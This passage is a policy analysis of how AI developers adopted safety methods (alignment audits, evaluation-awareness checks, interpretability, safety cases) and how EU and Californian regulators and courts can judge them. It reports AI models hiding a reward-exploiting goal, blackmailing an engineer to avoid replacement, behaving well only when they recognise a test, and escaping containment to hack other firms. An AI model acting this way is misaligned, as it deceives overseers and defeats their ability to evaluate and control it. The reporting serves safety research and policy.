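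Alignment audits look for harmful tendencies, such as deceiving the developer, rather than dangerous knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such a tendency. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded it and to hide this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, failed.

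Two months later, Anthropic published a broad alignment assessment with Claude Opus 4 and reported that, in a fictional scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. OpenAI and Anthropic then tested each other's public models and published the results in August 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI was testing whether a model behaved as intended before employees could use it outside the research environment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

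An audit is much less useful if the model knows it is being tested, since it may behave well only during the audit. In July 2024, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues included questions about this in *Me, Myself, and AI*, a benchmark of what models know about their own situation. Needham, Edkins and colleagues later measured the ability directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92.

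METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes recognised when it was being tested. The next month, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research published an experiment in which they trained o3 not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also recognised tests more often, which may explain part of the fall.

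Anthropic checked for the same problem by examining a model's internal activity. Interpretability researchers try to infer from this activity what a model is computing. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Towards Monosemanticity* how to separate a small model's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. Researchers can see when a feature is active, or suppress it and watch what changes.

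Nearly two years later, Anthropic used such techniques when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 for release. In about 13% of automated audit conversations, the model had said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more. It had therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test, and an ordinary audit would have missed this.

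Safety cases took about as long. In *Safety Cases*, published in March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues set out four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being capable, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. That October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* urged governments to encourage companies to write safety cases and to consider using them to judge compliance with future regulation.

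Anthropic came close to a full safety case in October 2025, with a pilot report, reviewed by METR, on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

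| Method | Research | Early use | Later use | Frontier AI duty at early use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers | January 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025; xAI, by August 2025 | None |
| Alignment audits | March 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, by November 2026 | None |
| Checks for test awareness | July 2024 | METR on OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Anthropic, September 2025 | EU |
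| Interpretability in release assessments | October 2023 | Anthropic, September 2025 | OpenAI brings in an interpretability company, November 2026 | EU |
| Safety cases | March 2024 | Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | OpenAI's guidelines, September 2026 | EU |

### What the dates suggest about motives

Weapons classifiers and alignment audits were both in use on products before any of the new duties applied. The test that produced the blackmail finding cost Anthropic money, gave it nothing to sell and made its model look more dangerous, so a company aiming only for minimal sufficient compliance would not have run it or published the result. The short gap between research and use is weaker evidence of fast adoption than it seems, because it partly reflects when Anthropic chose to publish its own research on both methods.

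Classifiers also have commercial value, so developers have reason to improve them whatever the law requires. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a design that cost one-fortieth as much to run as its baseline classifier and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Anthropic used classifiers in May 2025 because of a threshold in its own policy. OpenAI gave a similar reason in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* says Astra needed stronger safeguards because it was the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold. Written thresholds can evidently influence a company without a legal penalty. This partly supports laws like SB 53, although such laws let the developer move the threshold.

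A developer that adopted a method before the law required it may still have done so because of the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and companies were commenting on drafts of the code well before its duties applied, so a developer might have built in April what it expected to need in August. Existing practice also influenced the code. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the code's third draft with companies' public documents. For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. When a code draws largely on existing practice, signatories will seem to comply from the first day, even if the code has not changed what they do.

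Legal duties more plausibly influenced the adoption of checks for test awareness. The EU code asks signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and the first checks in the table date from the weeks after the duties began to apply. But both developers also had a practical reason, because they were already spending money on audits that a model could defeat if it suspected a test. Close timing can also be a coincidence. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53, but the model's assessment was already finished by then.

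xAI, which was late to publish a model card for Grok 4, comes closest to the pattern that would point to the law. It signed the safety chapter of the EU code at the end of July 2025, and in August it published both the card describing its filters and a final safety framework. Yet developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the European market before August 2025 into line with the Act, so the law did not yet require anything for Grok 4 itself. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had also publicly criticised xAI for the missing card. If the law did prompt xAI to act in August, it prompted more disclosure but also a framework without the draft's capability thresholds.

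### Methods that spread slowly

Interpretability is the oldest of the five methods in the table, and there is little evidence that it has spread beyond Anthropic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from within the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Giving Goodfire access is a step towards using interpretability in release decisions, but a developer could still release a model without relying on Goodfire's findings.

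Developers are sometimes slow to adopt a method because it works poorly, not because they are doing the minimum to comply. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, the tool used in much of the work on features, did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, and it made research on them a lower priority. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described "probes", small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and need much less compute, and said that their findings had helped the company deploy probes against misuse in Gemini. A duty to use the newest interpretability tool in early 2025 would have pushed Google towards the weaker method.

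Developers that publish models for anyone to download can't rely on weapons classifiers in their usual form, because users can run the models without the classifiers. These developers would need a different safeguard, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, or would have to stop publishing their models. A rule requiring classifiers would therefore cost them far more than it would cost other developers.

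Safety cases may have spread slowly because they are hard to write for AI. OpenAI said it is difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges with each increase in ability. Safety cases also expose a developer's reasoning to criticism more directly than other methods do. A classifier can work well without anyone outside the company understanding it, but a safety case is valuable because it lets somebody challenge the argument. A developer that fears the ratchet effect, or a lawsuit, has reason to keep such a document short or private.

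### OpenAI's changes in autumn 2026

OpenAI adopted its most expensive new safeguards after an accident. In July 2026, its models escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the escape and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as background. The company expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to its computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

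OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Safety cases are meant to supply the evidence for these reviews, so weak evidence can delay a model even if nobody has found a fault in it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence slows releases.

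The stages rely on different safeguards. 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, a Japanese news report, gives the fullest description:

- During research, OpenAI does not trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it trains models without internet access behind three layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out, and a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
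- Employees use the model with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour, partly by replaying records of real programming work. It also turns on the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that protect the public version.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, reviews the alerts from employees' use and publishes a system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

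Using weapons classifiers on its own staff goes beyond what OpenAI needs to sell a product, and so does the isolation. In September, an agent in training got around that isolation by exploiting a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers.

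When OpenAI's models escaped in July, the EU duties had applied to the company for 11 months and SB 53 for six. OpenAI had written a legal framework in that time, but it rebuilt its research environment only after the escape. One possible reason is that OpenAI applied the framework to models it had released and only "in some cases" to models in internal use. The model mainly responsible for the escape was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so the compliance documents may have covered internal research, where the failure occurred, least thoroughly.

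However, an accident also changes a developer's legal position, so exposure to an accident and exposure to the law are hard to separate. A regulator that might have accepted thin evidence about containment in June would find it hard to do so in August. In the economic models, this is a fall in q, the chance that the regulator accepts the cheaper package. OpenAI could also expect claims from people outside the company. On the day OpenAI published its November document, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over escapes from its test environments.

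Employees may also have mattered. More than 1,100 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Fortune reported in September that some people in the industry saw the companies' training pauses as a direct result of the letter. Pressure from competitors is a less likely cause of OpenAI's first pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the pause came days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to continue.

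### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic soon paused some training too. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet predefined security criteria before returning to its previous work. Like OpenAI, Anthropic made these changes in response to incidents.

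Anthropic explained its later delay differently. On 30 November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

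If this account is complete, the delay is strong evidence against the view that developers do only what a duty requires. Neither California's law nor the EU code specifies a level of alignment that a company must reach before pretraining. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause alone, arguing in its revised policy, in a passage that Futurism quotes, that a single developer's pause "could result in a world that is less safe". It later delayed voluntarily anyway. A developer that fears legal liability for its promises might well behave like this, but Anthropic cited its competitors in February, and by November it was arguing that the whole industry should slow down.

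Outsiders can do little to check how much Anthropic gave up by the delay. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

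Amodei presented the company's actions as first steps towards following legislation that he wants Congress to pass. He may be trying to raise rivals' costs, but someone who sincerely believed in the law would do the same. The public benefits either way if the practice is good.

Amodei also suggests how practices spread without a law. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This would reward a developer for adopting a practice first, which a legal threshold does not. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, giving rivals a false idea of its importance. Recruitment also favours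 practices that candidates can see and admire, which may not be the ones that lower risk most.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, are a recent example. Amodei proposed them in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to using them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended similar steps, and OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November. OpenAI could have been responding to Anthropic, the government or its own accident, since the order of events is consistent with all three.

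### OpenAI's account of its work under the EU code

OpenAI described its European compliance on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says it will show how the company has "strengthened" its approach in line with the EU framework. A reader looking for new methods will find few of them. Most of the practices it lists for safety and security are older than the duty:

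| Practice that OpenAI lists | In place since |
|---|---|
| Testing before release, with published system cards | 2023 or earlier |
| Network of outside experts who attack its models | 2023 |
| Preparedness Framework | 2023, updated in April 2025 |
| Model Spec, a public description of intended behaviour | 2024 |
| Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 |

Only the last practice in the table began after the duties applied. When OpenAI introduced that framework, it said the framework "applies relevant parts" of the approach in the older Preparedness Framework. In its account, OpenAI describes some recent activity, including a programme launched in May 2026 to give European cyber agencies and companies access to its most capable cyber models. OpenAI also mentions work to extend hidden watermarks from images to audio, but that falls under a separate code on AI-generated content. For the safety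 chapter, OpenAI names no evaluation that it adopted, replaced or improved because of the code. It also does not mention the escape earlier that month.

On this evidence, OpenAI was mostly describing existing practice in new terms. That doesn't necessarily mean the law failed, because a legal duty can stop a company that already meets the standard from weakening its practices when competition grows, and it lets a regulator ask about them. OpenAI also wrote the account for the general public, and the confidential reports it must send to the AI Office may describe newer methods. Still, if the code had led OpenAI to adopt a stronger test, the company would have had good reason to advertise it two days before enforcement began.

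When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, OpenAI said it would comply both because the law required it and because the law's goal matched the company's mission. A company with both motives may not know which one led it to run a particular test, and it cannot easily tell outsiders.

### Separating the law from other causes

Developers choose most of what outsiders learn about their methods. A company is more likely to announce a method that worked than one it dropped after a trial or rejected because of the cost. Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders is an exception. At OpenAI, any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, but an internal advisory group settles disagreements. The dates given for a method's first use are therefore dates of first disclosure. xAI's filters, for instance, may have been running before August 2025.

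There is also no good comparison group. Meta refused to sign the EU code, but Article 55 still binds it if it offers a model with systemic risk in Europe. California's main duties cover every large frontier developer, whichever state it is based in. Companies too small to be covered have less money and usually less capable models, so a difference in their methods would be weak evidence of the law's effect. Five methods and a handful of companies are too few for statistical analysis, and Anthropic accounts for much of the early adoption.

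OpenAI announced new safeguards on 18 August 2026, 16 days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but the company attributes them to its models' escape in July and to Astra's abilities. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that enforcement caused the changes. The start of enforcement might otherwise have offered a cleaner test, because the duties stayed the same while the penalties for ignoring them became enforceable. If a lagging developer had adopted an expensive method that month with nothing else going on, enforcement would have been the obvious explanation.

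## What regulators are able to check

Developers have had more to lose since EU enforcement began in August 2026, but a penalty rewards a better method only if the regulator can tell it is better. Some researchers treat regulators' limited knowledge of frontier models as a reason to prefer open-ended duties. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes this case in detail.

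### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers start with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties should watch closely how developers apply the principles, and governments should urgently build up regulators' expertise. As good practices emerge, the law should move towards specific rules. Some rules could be specific from the start, such as those on what developers must report about their models. But Schuett and colleagues would keep requirements for evaluations abstract, even in voluntary standards, because the methods are changing too fast.

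Their recommendations depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What Schuett and colleagues conclude from it |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | The law must adapt, and regulators need discretion |
| Many safety practices are new | Lawmakers often can't tell which conduct would keep risk acceptable |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Principles encourage investment in new methods, and fixed rules discourage it |
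| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Regulators must oversee developers closely |
| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Developers should do the work of finding adequate practices |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Principles are more workable than rules |
| Developers can handle legal uncertainty | Large companies can cope with vague duties |

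The third assumption resembles the supporters' prediction that freedom of method leads to better methods. Schuett and colleagues are undecided on the fourth. Developers with the wrong incentives might abuse their freedom under principles, but they might also tick boxes and game the wording under rules. Close oversight is meant to deal with both problems, so the argument relies heavily on the sixth assumption, that regulators can judge what developers show them.

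Schuett and colleagues say that judging a practice is "significantly easier" than specifying one, and that regulators can ask outside experts for help. This is plausible for many faults, because an official who reviews one set of safeguards doesn't have to foresee every other set a company might use. Some errors also take little expertise to find. For example, the Nimrod's safety case described a fire-suppression system that the aircraft did not have.

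When a developer reports that a dangerous-capability evaluation, such as a hacking test, found no dangerous ability, either the model is safe or the test was too weak. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and tests always clear harmless models. A strong test misses 10% of dangerous models, and a weak one misses 60%. Out of 100 models, the strong test clears 50 harmless models and five dangerous ones, so 9% of the models it clears are dangerous. The weak test clears 50 harmless models and 30 dangerous ones, so 38% of the models it clears are dangerous. A developer could report the same result from either test, but a model cleared by the weak test is about four times as likely to be dangerous.

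To tell the reports apart, a regulator has to estimate how often each test misses a danger, which depends on how well the testers brought out the model's abilities. Schuett and colleagues note that the best techniques for doing this can differ greatly between models, and that a developer's own staff know which ones work on theirs. They use this to argue that governments shouldn't write the tests, but it also makes it harder for a government to judge whether the staff tried hard enough.

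A regulator could partly test a developer's method by training a model to hide a known ability and asking the developer's team to find it, much as Anthropic's researchers hid an objective in a model to test alignment audits. If the team missed the ability in six trials out of ten, that would show its method was weak. However, a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that a model hides by itself, and the regulator would need skilled staff and access to models.

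### The AI Office's powers and staff

The European Commission enforces the EU duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

These fines are large enough to change the calculation in the three-package example, where C cost a developer $15 million more than B. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. If the company expected that fine, a 2.5% chance that the regulator would reject B would justify choosing C. With a fine of $60 million, the chance would have to be 25%. In Europe, a developer's choice therefore depends more on whether it thinks the AI Office would notice the difference between B and C than on the maximum penalty.

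The AI Office has few people to check compliance. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September, the New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

Suppose a unit of this size receives 32 safety reports a year, each covering four kinds of risk, and 18 of its staff can judge technical evidence. If each works 200 days a year, they have about 112 days of work for each report, or 28 for each risk. That is enough to read a report closely, question the developer and repeat some of the quicker tests, but not to repeat a human uplift study. The same staff also have to deal with incidents, which leaves less time for reports.

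The AI Office can get outside help. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. An EU regulation (EUR-Lex) also provides for a panel of independent scientists to support enforcement. Guidance such as RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* covers how to design, run and document evaluations, and is written partly for policymakers who must judge how rigorous an evaluation is. It is most useful for spotting faults that are visible in the documentation, like an uplift study with too few participants.

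The Commission's ability to detect systemic risks through its own tests depends on what developers let it use, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. In its comments on draft rules for these tests, the group argued that the rules should list the forms of access the Commission can demand. The draft would let the Commission require developers to disable logging during its tests. If logging stayed on, a developer could record the questions and train its next model to give reassuring answers.

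### What the first requests asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expects companies to have worked out which duties apply to them, drafted their documents, appointed a representative and either signed the code or found another way to comply. An official can check all of this without judging a company's safety methods. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art evaluation.

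Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they take account of outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

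Some of these subjects bear on the quality of a developer's methods. An outside evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may miss abilities that its refusals hide, so asking about access helps show how much the outside test is worth. Still, a developer can answer by describing what it does. Virkkunen did not mention any question about whether a better test was available or why the developer had not used it. The Commission also sent requests about copyright, mainly concerning missing documents, to more than 30 companies that had not published a required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

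The AI Office doesn't rely only on formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. Signatories of the code also send the Office a safety report before each release. The Office may have criticised a weak evaluation in private, and the developer may have improved it without any public announcement. But other developers can't learn from private criticism that better methods matter.

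In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Of the questions reported so far, the last comes closest to addressing the quality of a method, because a developer that relies on monitoring needs a replacement if monitoring stops working.

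### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first formal cases may come from accidents rather than weak evaluations. The European Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026 over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission's legal position is uncertain. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the agents had escaped from test environments. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies. A court might therefore decide the case on what the law covers, without considering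 whether the developers' methods were good enough.

Even a successful case would give developers only limited guidance about evaluations. The Commission can tell that a model has broken into another company's computers without judging the quality of any test. Because such failures are easy to see, a large fine would give developers a strong reason to contain their models better. It would reveal little about whether the AI Office would accept a cheap test of biological knowledge, since a weak test of that kind could go unnoticed for years.

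Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have addressed this weakness in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

### What California receives

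Under SB 53, frontier developers report serious incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send it summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every quarter. California could learn from these summaries about dangers inside a company before the company releases a model. But the act gives the agency no power to order a test or reject a method, and only the Attorney General can sue.

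Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as "a continuous feedback loop". It also says the law's standard for catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that courts and regulators could apply. The statute offers little support for such a duty, because poor mitigation is not in itself a violation.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began roughly this way, when an outside group compared OpenAI's conduct with the company's published framework.

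Whistleblowers could be more useful than this criticism implies. SB 53 extends protections for them, as FPF's *California's SB 53* notes, and a developer's staff know things a summary can easily leave out, including how hard they tried to bring out a model's abilities. If a company claimed to have tested a model thoroughly and an employee showed that it hadn't, the Attorney General could enforce the ban on misleading statements.

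*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, discusses how California should put SB 53 into practice. Its title refers to an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended before the law passed. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies, so they would not expect it to settle which methods are best.

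They consider how specific safety frameworks should be to be one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also conclude that California needs to strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models and ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. This brings them closer to ARI's criticism than the title suggests, since much of the capacity to verify has yet to be built.

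Detailed requirements and skilled review depend on each other. If California asked for more detail without being able to check it, developers could satisfy the state by writing longer documents. But even skilled reviewers could do little with a framework that promises only "appropriate" evaluations.

Regulators can gain expertise by hiring, but they recruit from the same small pool of experts as the companies they oversee. Among the report's contributors, for example, one member of the writing group now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI.

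### Government testers and private auditors

A government institute with its own specialists could judge an evaluation by running a better one. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but developers can decline to take part. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give the institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed a few days later to having outside evaluators inside the company. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith. But when testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse it for the model it is least confident about.

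Schuett and colleagues suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and Hungary has proposed something similar for EU safety teams, according to Martino Lena. Officials who sat with the testers could see how much effort went into an evaluation, which the final report may not show. They might also come to share the assumptions of the people around them.

Private auditors are the other main source of help. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reports that California's legislature has also sent the governor a bill for a voluntary scheme in which independent bodies would check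 companies' safety claims.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors and minimum standards. If the standards cover only a company's procedures for checking its own work, an auditor could confirm that a safety review took place without judging whether the evaluation behind it was sound.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to accept the minimum. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. It finds that the developer's evaluation of biological risk is weak. If it says so, there is a 50% chance that the developer will replace it, an expected loss of $2.5 million. If it approves the evaluation, there is a 5% chance that someone will expose the mistake and cost it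 $20 million in lost business and legal claims. That is an expected loss of only $1 million, so the auditor does better financially by approving.

If a public body assigned auditors for fixed terms, a developer couldn't replace an auditor for being strict or reporting honestly. Developers could still pay for the audits through a common fund. The regulator could also recheck some audits itself. If this raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 15%, approving a weak evaluation would cost the auditor $3 million on average, and the auditor would do better to report the problem.

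Standards can also fall when every auditor is honest. Suppose one auditor believes that a capable model needs a human uplift study, another would accept a shorter test in which testers try hard to bring out the model's abilities, and a third is satisfied with a question-and-answer test. A developer that wants the cheapest acceptable audit hires the third. New Zealand's property developers had a similar choice when they could hire a private certifier instead of using the local authority. Assigning auditors to developers would help, as would a common standard for what auditors must examine. A ban on financial ties wouldn't solve this, because the lenient auditor may have none.

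The AI Office is working on a partial solution for the outside evaluators that the EU code requires. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposed system for scoring them on their qualifications and independence. The Office discussed the proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Under it, evaluators should understand the risk, have the skills to test for it and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. If competence scores reflected how demanding an evaluator's tests were, a developer that hired the most lenient evaluator would have to explain that evaluator's low score.

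Evaluators will find it hard to be financially independent in such a small market. A specialised evaluator with only six or so possible clients may earn much of its income from one or two of them. It also needs developers' permission to use unreleased models, and a developer could punish a critical report by giving the evaluator less access next time. But good evaluators are scarce, so a respected one may be able to refuse a developer's conditions.

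The think tank interface proposes that the EU code require outside assessment by default and exempt a developer only if it can't find a qualified assessor in a four-week search. It expects this requirement to give new evaluation organisations enough certainty to enter the market, and it wants the AI Office to accredit them. Each evaluator could depend less on a single client if there were more of them, but developers would also have a wider choice of lenient evaluators without accreditation.

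Assigning auditors also has a drawback. An auditor that works with one developer for years learns how its models behave and which techniques bring out their abilities, and a newly assigned one has to learn this from scratch. A regulator could keep some of this knowledge by assigning auditors for several years at a time.

### Disclosing when testing stopped

Martino Lena proposes a way for the AI Office to learn more from developers' own reports. Many decisions in safety testing look technical but involve a judgement about which errors or risks are acceptable. The AI Office would publish a list of the steps in a model's development where such judgements are unavoidable. Developers would remain free to make any choice, but would have to record what they decided at each step and why.

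Martino Lena gives the example of a model that refuses a dangerous request during a test of its abilities. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, treating the model as able but unwilling to help. This may overstate what a model can do, whereas counting refusals as failures may understate it. A regulator that knew only the final score could not tell how a developer had counted refusals. OpenAI disclosed its choice, but nothing required it to say that this was a judgement about which error was worse.

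A developer's decision to stop testing is the clearest example of what a regulator could gain from disclosure. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 50% on a hacking test. Its team tries five increasingly elaborate ways of bringing out the model's abilities, and the model scores 20%, 26%, 32%, 38% and 44%. The team stops there and reports that the model scored 44%, below the threshold. If it also had to disclose each score and its reason for stopping, an official with little technical training could see that the scores were rising by six points each time and that the next attempt might well reach 50%.

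The code already requires developers to justify some choices, including their criteria for acceptable risk, but Martino Lena argues that developers still decide how much to justify and what counts as an adequate justification. A common list would make it harder for them to avoid mentioning an awkward decision, and would let the AI Office see which developers regularly stop earlier than others.

Developers would have the same incentives when writing these disclosures as when writing other documents. A developer could write after every evaluation that it stopped because further testing was unlikely to change the result, and lawyers might soon settle on standard wording for all companies. Disclosure would work better if developers had to report the scores from each attempt along with an explanation, and if the AI Office sometimes continued a test from where the developer stopped.

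## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

A regulator usually reviews a developer's methods before anything has gone wrong, but a court normally examines them after an accident, when the victim's lawyers have a strong reason to look for a better method the developer could have used. Lawsuits could therefore expose weak methods that regulators miss, if judges and juries treat failing to use a better method as a fault.

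### What a court counts as reasonable care

In American negligence law, a company must take the care that a reasonable company would have taken in its position. The victim has to show that the company fell short and that this caused the harm. In practice, the victim's lawyers pick a particular precaution that the company left out, and the court decides whether the company should have taken it (Mark Grady, *Untaken Precautions*, 1989).

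In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. P is best understood as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident.

Suppose an extra barrier around a research network costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. The barrier prevents $4 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If it cut the chance only from 2% to 1%, it would prevent $1 million a year, and the developer could reasonably leave it out. Juries seldom do this calculation, and nobody has reliable figures for doing it with AI.

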